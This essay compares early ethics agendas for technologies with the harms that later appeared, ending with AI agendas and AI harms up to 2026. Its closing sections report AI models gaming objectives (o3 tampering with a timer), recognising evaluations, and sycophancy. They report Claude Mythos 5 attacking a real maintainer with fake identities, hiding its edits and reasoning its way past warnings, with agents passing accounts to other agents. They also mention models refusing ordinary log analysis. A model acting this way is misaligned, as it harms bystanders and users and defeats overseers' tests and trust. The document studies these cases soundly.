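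The difference between individuals' attention and institutions' resources matters most for an ethics agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against speculative risks distracting individuals from present ones, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nordmann is clearly right in the narrow sense that an ethicist who spends a year on mind-reading cannot spend the same year on deep-brain stimulation.

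A present concern can also crowd out others. King and colleagues describe how ethicists writing about stem cells concentrated on the moral status of embryos and neglected the exploitation of women, informed consent and the ownership of cell lines. That debate was not speculative, because scientists were already destroying embryos. King and colleagues also think it likely that grey goo took attention from better topics, but they offer no measurements.

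Budgets can grow over several years. The Human Genome Project set aside 5% of its money for ethical, legal and social questions, giving ethicists funds they would not otherwise have had. Something similar may have happened with AI. In 2023, when warnings about extinction were getting unusual attention, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's grant to the group two years earlier had been $570,000 over five years. Ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and related problems. These sums might have been larger or smaller without the warnings, but the warnings plainly did not eliminate funding for present harms.

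Alarm about a speculative danger of nanotechnology may have helped draw attention to a more mundane one. A member of the British working group on the subject recalled in Physics World that remarks by Prince Charles had led to banner headlines about grey goo. According to The Independent's *The Big Question*, the prince's concerns led to an investigation by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. His concerns were probably not the only cause, since activists were already calling for a moratorium and the industry was growing. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the report by the Royal Society and its engineering counterpart, called for immediate research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, and for rules to limit exposure.

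Swierstra's impression that toxic particles dominated public attention also seems to contradict the charge that ethicists were preoccupied with the far future. Both could be true if officials and journalists focused on the particles while philosophers wrote about minds. In that case, speculation took up philosophers' time, and patients with electrodes in their brains had more reason to object to it than workers who handled nanotubes.

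## How much of the mismatch is real: prevention, chance and hindsight

Confirmed injuries from nanoparticles may be rare because the particles were never very dangerous, or because limits on workers' exposure prevented some injuries. It is hard to tell which, because when a warning leads people to prevent a harm, there are no injuries to show that the warning was right. An agenda can also look worse than it was because of bad luck, because its omissions seem obvious in hindsight, or because people who write about failed agendas pick technologies that are famous for their surprises.

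### Harms that warnings may have prevented

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar presents discriminatory machine learning as a case of successful prevention. Machine learning systems find patterns in past data, so a system that learns from biased hiring decisions may repeat the bias. Lazar says the harm from such systems has so far been smaller than a reader of the research might have feared, and he credits the researchers. They showed early that careless use would produce predictable bias, proposed ways to reduce it, and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. He gives no figures for how much harm happened or how much the researchers prevented.

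The same facts fit at least two other explanations. The harm may never have been likely to grow large, for instance because companies were slow to hand important decisions to software, or because the people it replaced were just as biased. Or the harm may be large but poorly measured, because people rarely find out why an algorithm turned them down for a flat.

One way to choose between these explanations is to compare systems whose makers faced criticism with similar systems whose makers did not. Face analysis software allows a small comparison of this kind. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about 21–35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, the three companies'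 error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2%, 4% and 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. This is what we would expect if criticism had prevented harm, but nobody had measured the Amazon and Kairos programs at the start, and misjudging a photograph is much less serious than denying someone a job.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a system that had escaped early scrutiny, software that American hospitals were using to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost rather than how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected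 from 18% to 47%.

These studies support part of Lazar's claim. Researchers reduced some bias, and at least one widely used system that they had not yet examined was badly biased. But the studies don't show that research explains most of the gap between what people feared and what happened. Showing that would require audits of a random sample of working systems, some built with methods for reducing bias and some without, along with records of how people made the same decisions before the systems were introduced.

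The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, is an older example. Its ethics programme made the privacy and fair use of genetic information an early priority. People feared that health insurers and employers would reject anyone with a gene linked to disease. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers, and employers with at least 15 workers, from rejecting people on the basis of genetic information. Proven cases have been rare since then, but that alone does not show that the law prevented the harm.

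But proven cases were already rare before the law. Many states had passed their own laws in the 1990s, so Mark Hall and Stephen Rich could compare states with and without them. In 2000 they reported finding almost no well-documented cases of health insurers using genetic tests that predict future illness. This was true before and after states passed their laws, and in states without one. Insurers probably had little to gain from using the tests, since few healthy people had taken one and customers often changed insurers within a few years.

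Some evidence points the other way. In a 1996 survey of 332 members of support groups for people with genetic disorders, 22% believed that an insurer had refused health cover to them or a relative because of the disorder. In 2001 the federal government sued a railway company for secretly testing workers with wrist injuries for a genetic predisposition. The survey recorded only beliefs, though, and insurers may have been reacting to existing illness rather than to genes.

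The 2008 law does not cover life insurance, so if the law had been preventing widespread discrimination elsewhere, one might expect to find a lot of it among life insurers. Yann Joly and colleagues reviewed the international research in 2013 and found strong evidence of a systematic problem only for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. However, insurers in some countries had agreed to limit their use of genetic tests, so this comparison is imperfect too.

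Genetic discrimination in American health insurance before 2008 looks more like a feared harm that never occurred than one that was prevented. But national publicity could have restrained insurers in every state, and Hall and Rich's comparison between states would not detect that. The 2008 law may prevent more discrimination now that testing is cheap and common, and it may have reassured some people who were avoiding useful tests. The evidence is better for laboratory accidents with recombinant DNA, because scientists relaxed their precautions and could see what happened.

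### What a random list would score

Even without prevention, a low score may mean very little. Suppose a new technology has 40 conceivable harms, five of which will prove to be the main ones, and a committee with no insight picks eight at random. Each pick has a 5 in 40 chance of being a main harm, so the list will contain 8 × 5/40 = 1 main harm on average.

The list contains none if all five main harms are among the 32 that the committee did not pick. The chance of this is 32/40 for one main harm. If that harm is off the list, 31 of the remaining 39 harms are also off it, so the chance for the next is 31/39, and so on:

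32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 × 28/36 ≈ 0.306

A committee that picked at random would therefore omit every main harm about 31% of the time.

Suppose that a skilled committee lists three of the five main harms, and work on those three prevents half of them. On average, a later researcher would find only 1.5 main harms on the list, not much better than the random committee's 1. If the work had an even chance of preventing each of the three, the two committees' possible scores would overlap heavily.

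| Main harms a later researcher finds on the list | Random committee | Skilled committee, after prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 43.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| 3 or more | 4.6% | 12.5% |

A researcher who found one main harm on a list could hardly tell which committee wrote it. Half the time, the skilled committee's list would include one main harm or none. Replacing the prevented harms with the next largest ones would not help much, because only five of the other 35 harms are on the list.

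The figure of 40 is invented, and the result depends on it. With 100 conceivable harms, a random list of eight would omit all five main ones 65% of the time, so even two correct entries would suggest some skill. Nobody knows the real number for any technology, and a researcher can change the count by splitting or merging harms.

Luck also affects which harms become large. Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, point out that people who imagine a technology's future can reduce some kinds of uncertainty by looking up missing facts and consulting other fields to find factors they have left out. But they can't learn through study whether a particular fake video will go viral. Similarly, if hardly anyone had wanted Bitcoin, ransomware might have remained a minor problem, and a committee that ignored it in 1989 would now seem to have made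 a reasonable choice.

### Why omitted harms look obvious afterwards

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence that said which of four possible outcomes had occurred, although most of these students were given a false outcome. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

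Knowing an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. Students who believed the Gurkas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result.

Believing they knew the outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who did not know the outcome rated this fact 4.3. Those who thought the British had won rated it 5.8, presumably because it seemed to explain the victory.

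In another experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told. When he asked a different group to guess how uninformed students had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People therefore overestimated both what they would have foreseen and what others had foreseen.

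Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's database of replications lists one success and two failures under the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The success, with 890 participants, found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12 when the researchers pooled all the comparisons. The other failure may come from the same project, because its description is so similar. A different experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found a gap of 11 points, close to Fischhoff's original figure. Many of its participants lowered their estimates appropriately when asked to set the outcome aside. The bias is therefore probably real, but it varies in size and may be partly correctable.

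Hindsight could easily distort the study of ethics agendas. Someone who knows about sexual extortion will notice the public list of friends on a MySpace profile from 2008, but that list was one of dozens of features, most of which never helped a criminal. A reader who finds the danger obvious may conclude that the people who overlooked it were careless and that sensible people would do better next time. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff describes the extreme result as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

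Warnings made before the harm are useful evidence because they show that at least one person saw the danger. But a historian who looks for a warning after the event will usually find one. The newspapers that warned early about cars must also have printed many warnings of harms that never happened. We can't tell much from a single correct warning about whether a committee should have listened to it, unless we know how often similar warnings were right.

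The sociologist Allan Mazur examined how often warnings about the health risks of technology proved right. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he took 31 public controversies from between 1948 and 1971, using a list that another researcher had compiled. With decades of later evidence, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from officials or campaigners, and when they did not appear amid other health scares. The amount of publicity they received made no difference to whether they were right.

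By this measure, a committee that had acted on every prominent warning would have been wrong about 42% of the time. That error rate is tolerable if acting means a small investigation, but not if it means banning a product. Mazur counted only warnings that became public controversies, so the error rate for obscure ones could be much higher. His pattern also has important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, who was writing as a journalist soon after a false alarm about cranberries when she warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*.

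### Choosing technologies known for surprises

People study genetic engineering, the internet, robotics and social media partly because their effects were surprising, so these are not a random sample of technologies. If committees picked lists at random for 13 technologies, and each list had a 30.6% chance of omitting every main harm, about four of the lists would do so. A historian who wrote about only those four could make chance look like a systematic failure.

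In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of case studies that were all about good warnings governments had failed to act on. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner later collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They confirmed only four as false alarms: the 1976 American swine flu scare, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

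Mazur rejected 42% of his warnings as false alarms, while Hansen and Tickner rejected about 5% of theirs, even though Mazur's book was one of their main sources. Much of the difference comes from their definitions. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that there was no danger. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. His objection seems fair, and it also applies to separating unrealised concerns from averted harms, because that depends on how much proof a researcher demands.

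Scoring every prediction in a set is a better way to avoid picking only memorable failures. In the largest such study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, from reports published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast for the year 2000 made in 1990 counted as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, and longer forecasts had proportionally more leeway. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) were correct. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, at 48%. Those based on expert opinion, which is how most ethics committees work, did worst among the methods with a reasonable sample, at 16%. But the expert forecasts all came from one 1964 report, so they may not be representative of expert forecasting in general.

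Other studies have found similar rates. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), about 80% of their forecasts on computers and communication were correct. The same review cites a study in which 38–39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did.

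*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This matters for ethics agendas because they consist almost entirely of predictions about effects. Wise also found that specialists in a technology predicted no better than other people. That counts against relying on engineers to list harms, but it doesn't show whether someone who studies fraud or workplace injuries would do better.

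In 2009, a group of conservation scientists produced something much closer to an agenda, a list of 15 little-known issues that might greatly affect wildlife. They reviewed the list a decade later in *Ten Years On*. Five issues, including microplastic pollution, appeared to have had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. This is an impressive record, although the scientists were assessing their own list and some of the issues, such as synthetic meat, are not necessarily harms.

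Mullins could not verify 43% of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess, and the funder had chosen the reports partly for their analytical rigour, so typical forecasts may be worse. More importantly, all these studies measure how many predictions came true, not how many of the important events someone had predicted. The conservation scientists could have been right about all 15 issues and still missed the five worst developments of the decade.

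To measure omissions, a researcher would have to choose technologies without looking at how they turned out. For example, the researcher could take every technology that the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined in a given year, rank the later harms of each by a fixed measure, and then check which of those harms the original reports omitted.

### What survives

Prevention cannot explain why a harm that happened was missing from the list. In the invented example, the skilled committee omitted two of the five main harms, no matter how well its work on the other three went. The possibility of prevention therefore matters for judging fears about genetic discrimination, but it does little to excuse the omission of online fraud or injuries in robotic warehouses.

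Any one of these omissions could be due to chance, and their large number could be due to the choice of technologies. But neither explains why many of the omissions are similar. Weapons-making, online fraud, a faster pace of work and the effects of social media on teenagers' moods all involve technology working as its makers intended. If chance alone were responsible, the early agendas would have missed just as many leaks, crashes and malfunctions.

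Prevention may explain part of this pattern. Engineers are good at fixing faults once somebody has listed them, as the fall in robot injuries in Ohio suggests. So the harms that remain after a few decades will tend to come from how people use a product, even if the original committee was unbiased. Hindsight may also have made the pattern look neater than it is, because whoever noticed it already knew the outcomes.

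The records of how people drew up the agendas are stronger evidence. Baltimore's exclusions at Asilomar, the early preference of the attorneys general for identity checks and the robot ethicists' borrowed headings would be selection effects whatever harms came later. Some records also include a dated warning from inside the process, such as the Asilomar working group's statement about military uses. Hindsight may make that warning seem more persuasive than it was in 1975, but the organisers did have it.

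There is enough evidence to conclude that selection effects kept some foreseeable harms off early agendas. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has yet counted such omissions across technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out.

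## How AI agendas compare with AI harms up to 2026

AI researchers, ethicists and companies wrote many agendas before chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022. Those agendas can now be checked against harms that their writers had not yet seen. The comparison is less conclusive than for genetic engineering or the early internet, because AI has been in wide use for only about four years and some concerns are about systems that nobody has built.

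### Five agendas from 2009 to 2019

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a panel of leading researchers to think about AI's effects on society. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, chosen partly to recall the biologists' 1975 meeting there. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarises the discussions. One group discussed the popular fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panel was sceptical about this and about any large-scale loss of control, and the group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Other groups wanted more work on privacy, malware that learns about its victims, legal liability, and machines that "appear to care and nurture" but feel nothing.

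Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had felt no great urgency. Warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computer vision was finally starting to work.

Some of the researchers who took the warnings more seriously wanted problems they could work on straight away. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

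- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it switches off its own vision and stops finding any.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn which stray objects to throw away, although people can rarely check its choices.
- Safe exploration: while experimenting with ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
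- Distributional shift: it uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics, but left those subjects to others. They chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today", a selection effect they stated openly.

AI researchers met at Asilomar again in January 2017 and produced the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles covering research culture, ethics and longer-term issues. New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* reports that the organisers kept a principle only if 90% of the scientists agreed with it. This rule favours vague wording. One principle calls for efforts against catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact", which hardly anyone could oppose and no later event could contradict. The principle against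 an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons is more specific.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 researchers from universities, companies and civil society groups, covered deliberate misuse of AI over about the next five years. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin led the work. The report described specific crimes, including personalised scam emails written by software, voice impersonation, and fabricated videos of state leaders. In one scenario, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister.

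By 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had surveyed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Transparency appeared in 73, but no principle appeared in all 84.

| Agenda | What came first | Other concerns | Missing or set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Loss of control, as an unlikely outcome | Privacy, malware, liability, machines that seem to care | Bias, lost jobs, fabricated images |
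| Concrete Problems, 2016 | Side effects and reward hacking | Oversight, exploration, unfamiliar settings | Privacy, security, fairness, economics |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Making research beneficial | Privacy, shared prosperity, autonomous weapons, self-improving systems | Fraud, fabricated images, users' mental health |
| Malicious Use, 2018 | Attacks on computers | Attacks with drones and robots, surveillance, political fakes | Accidents, mass unemployment |
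| 84 guidelines, to 2019 | Transparency (73 of 84) | Fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47) | Sustainability (14) and solidarity (6) were rare |

### What incident counts measure

No agency systematically counts the people harmed by AI. The closest substitute is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford's annual AI Index, drawing on this database, reports 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

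Editors build the database largely from news stories, so an event usually has to interest a journalist to be included. A robotaxi that hits a dog will probably make the local news, but a program that unfairly rejects a tenant probably won't. Suppose one kind of harm happens 100 times a year and half the cases reach the press, while another happens 10,000 times and one case in a thousand does. The database will contain 50 incidents of the first and 10 of the second, so the rarer harm will look five times as common.

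Incidents also vary widely in scale. One entry may describe a single embarrassing chatbot reply, while another may cover millions of images. The growth from 233 to 362 incidents could reflect more harm, more use of AI, more journalists covering the subject or more diligent editors. The database is good evidence that a kind of harm exists, but it can't reliably show how much of it there is.

### Fraud, hacking and sexual images

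The Malicious Use report predicted crime well. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fake. The FBI counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of roughly $893 million, or about 4% of the year's losses to internet crime. The true share could be much higher, because victims can't tell whether software wrote a well-written message.

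The forecast about hacking was also right, if a little early. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. People picked the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. The attacks succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work. The AAAI panel had urged research on AI-aided malware as early as 2009, when it knew of no such attack.

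None of the five agendas contained much about harms that safety measures themselves might cause. After an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's investigators asked leading commercial models to analyse the logs. The models refused because the logs were full of attack commands. According to the company's account, quoted in henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, it instead used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

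The agendas did much worse on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. In December 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornography. The Malicious Use report came out two months later, and its main example of fake video was a state leader making inflammatory remarks. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96% were pornographic. Around New Year 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total is rough, because the centre extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudes, but the harm would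 be large even if the true number were many times smaller.

Fake nudes cause a different kind of harm from fake political speeches, though a generous scorer could say the early warnings were right about fake video and wrong only about who would appear in it. A fake speech by a president does damage only if people believe it, whereas a fake nude can humiliate a schoolgirl even when everyone in her class knows it is fake. Security researchers were looking for ways to deceive the public, which may be why a much cruder use that already existed did not stand out to them.

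### Election deepfakes

The fear that fake videos would swing elections peaked in 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held elections. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them to stay home. Biden still won, as a write-in candidate. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from that year and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain found no sign that AI-made material had measurably changed the result of the British or European elections.

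According to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), spending on AI-generated advertisements in the American midterms was over 3,000 times as high as in 2024. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican party. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, while others used it to fabricate their opponents' words, including a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the 220 videos that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified by 11 October did not disclose the use of AI.

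The spending figures measure how much campaigns used AI, not whether the advertisements changed votes. The 3,000-fold increase mostly reflects the tiny starting figure for 2024, which works out at about $60,000. A campaign may use AI just because it is cheaper than a film crew. Experiments on earlier American campaigns found that ordinary political advertising has very small effects, and nobody has yet shown that AI-made advertisements work better than conventional ones. To test this, researchers would have to show voters one kind or the other at random and compare their choices.

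Conversations with chatbots may matter more than video. In an experiment before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. But the participants had agreed to take part, and a real campaign would first have to persuade people to chat.

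### Chatbots and the people who confide in them

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversation with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Other lawsuits concern delusions. In one, the estate of a Connecticut woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's belief that she was plotting against him, before he killed her and himself.

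There is enough evidence to conclude that chatbots have made some vulnerable people worse, but not enough to estimate how many. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. But roughly one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so a service this large would have many users in crisis even if it only helped them. The lawsuits describe individual conversations in much more detail, but plaintiffs choose which passages to quote, and a court filing can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

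In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only output recommendations, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with machines that control industrial processes. This now looks like the paper's clearest wrong forecast, because a chatbot that only produces text can still greatly affect someone who talks to it for hours every night. The AAAI panel came closer when it asked about machines that appear to care, much as the robot ethicists had when they worried about attachment to humanoids. But the panel raised this as a topic for psychologists rather than as a danger to life.

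Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear, is harder to score. Safety researchers predicted it and explained how it would arise. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate answers higher for agreeing with them, training rewards agreement even when those people are wrong. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at a philanthropic foundation, described models that would become "sycophants" in this way. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues measured the behaviour and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's political opinions back to them.

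In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted that its pre-release tests had not specifically tracked sycophancy, even though researchers had been publishing tests for it for more than two years. Some of its testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but the company gave more weight to good ratings from users.

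So the behaviour was on the safety agenda, but researchers had mostly worried about its effect on supervision. A model that flatters its supervisors may hide bad work from them, which becomes dangerous when it is doing something they can't check. Few expected the first serious victims to be lonely or delusional users whose ideas a chatbot kept praising. It seems fairest to count the injury to users as omitted from the early safety agenda and to give researchers full credit for predicting the mechanism. By 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had come closer with a list from another tradition, which warned that people might trust human-like language models too much and use them unsafely.

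### Models that game their objectives and notice tests

The best-confirmed technical forecast is Amodei and colleagues' prediction that reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly written goal, would persist as systems became more capable. Programmers had already been collecting stories of such behavior for decades. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When METR asked it to make a program run faster, for example, it tampered with the timer.

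Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine might behave well during testing because it understood that people were watching. No system could do this at the time. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites figures from Anthropic, which examined the internals of its Mythos 5.2 model during automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers linked signs that the model was treating the situation as a test to a real choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and without that information it is hard to know how far to trust a good audit result.

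### The British test of July 2026

Side effects, the first of the five concrete problems, appeared in a serious form in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network and ran the task 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the open internet. The institute catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

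In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping harmful code into software that other people will reuse. It submitted the code to a real open-source project, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute has found no resulting harm. Another agent left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

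The institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed no legitimate solution existed. Willison, a software developer and blogger, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. This is a fair criticism of the test, but nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and some overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

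The institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could do no damage, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

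After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they could not test that without access to the training.

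Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that its tool results were fake. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but this isn't reassuring because, according to its reasoning, it was deterred mainly by practical obstacles and not by the harm it might do.

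Anthropic's newer models hardly ever attacked. They also reasoned that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. The institute therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. The problem Bostrom worried about is now an ordinary obstacle to measuring whether models are improving.

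Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%), and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That rate does not show how often such behaviour occurs elsewhere. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched some 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training. It found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, all during hacking exercises that a contractor had accidentally connected to the internet. Its first, smaller search had missed one of the four. These cases are known only because companies and a government institute searched their own records and published what they found. People who compile incident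 databases would have no way of learning about similar behaviour at a less forthcoming company.

### Neglected harms, or too early to score?

With the five categories applied, the record up to late 2026 looks roughly like this.

| Harm or concern | Closest entry on an early agenda | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices and faces | Malicious Use | Anticipated |
| AI-aided hacking | AAAI panel; Malicious Use | Anticipated |
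| Models that game their objectives | Concrete Problems | Anticipated |
| Agents that attack bystanders to finish a task | Side effects, in Concrete Problems | Anticipated as behaviour, with little damage so far |
| Suicides and delusions linked to chatbots | The AAAI panel's machines that appear to care | Anticipated in outline by the panel, omitted from Concrete Problems |
| Sexual deepfakes | Fake videos of state leaders | Omitted |
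| Discriminatory decisions | Fairness, in 68 of 84 guidelines | Anticipated, and partly averted if Lazar is right |
| Deepfakes that decide elections | Malicious Use | Unrealised |
| Assassination by service robot | Malicious Use | Unrealised |
| Large-scale loss of control | AAAI panel (as unlikely); Asilomar AI Principles | Has not happened, and nobody set a date |

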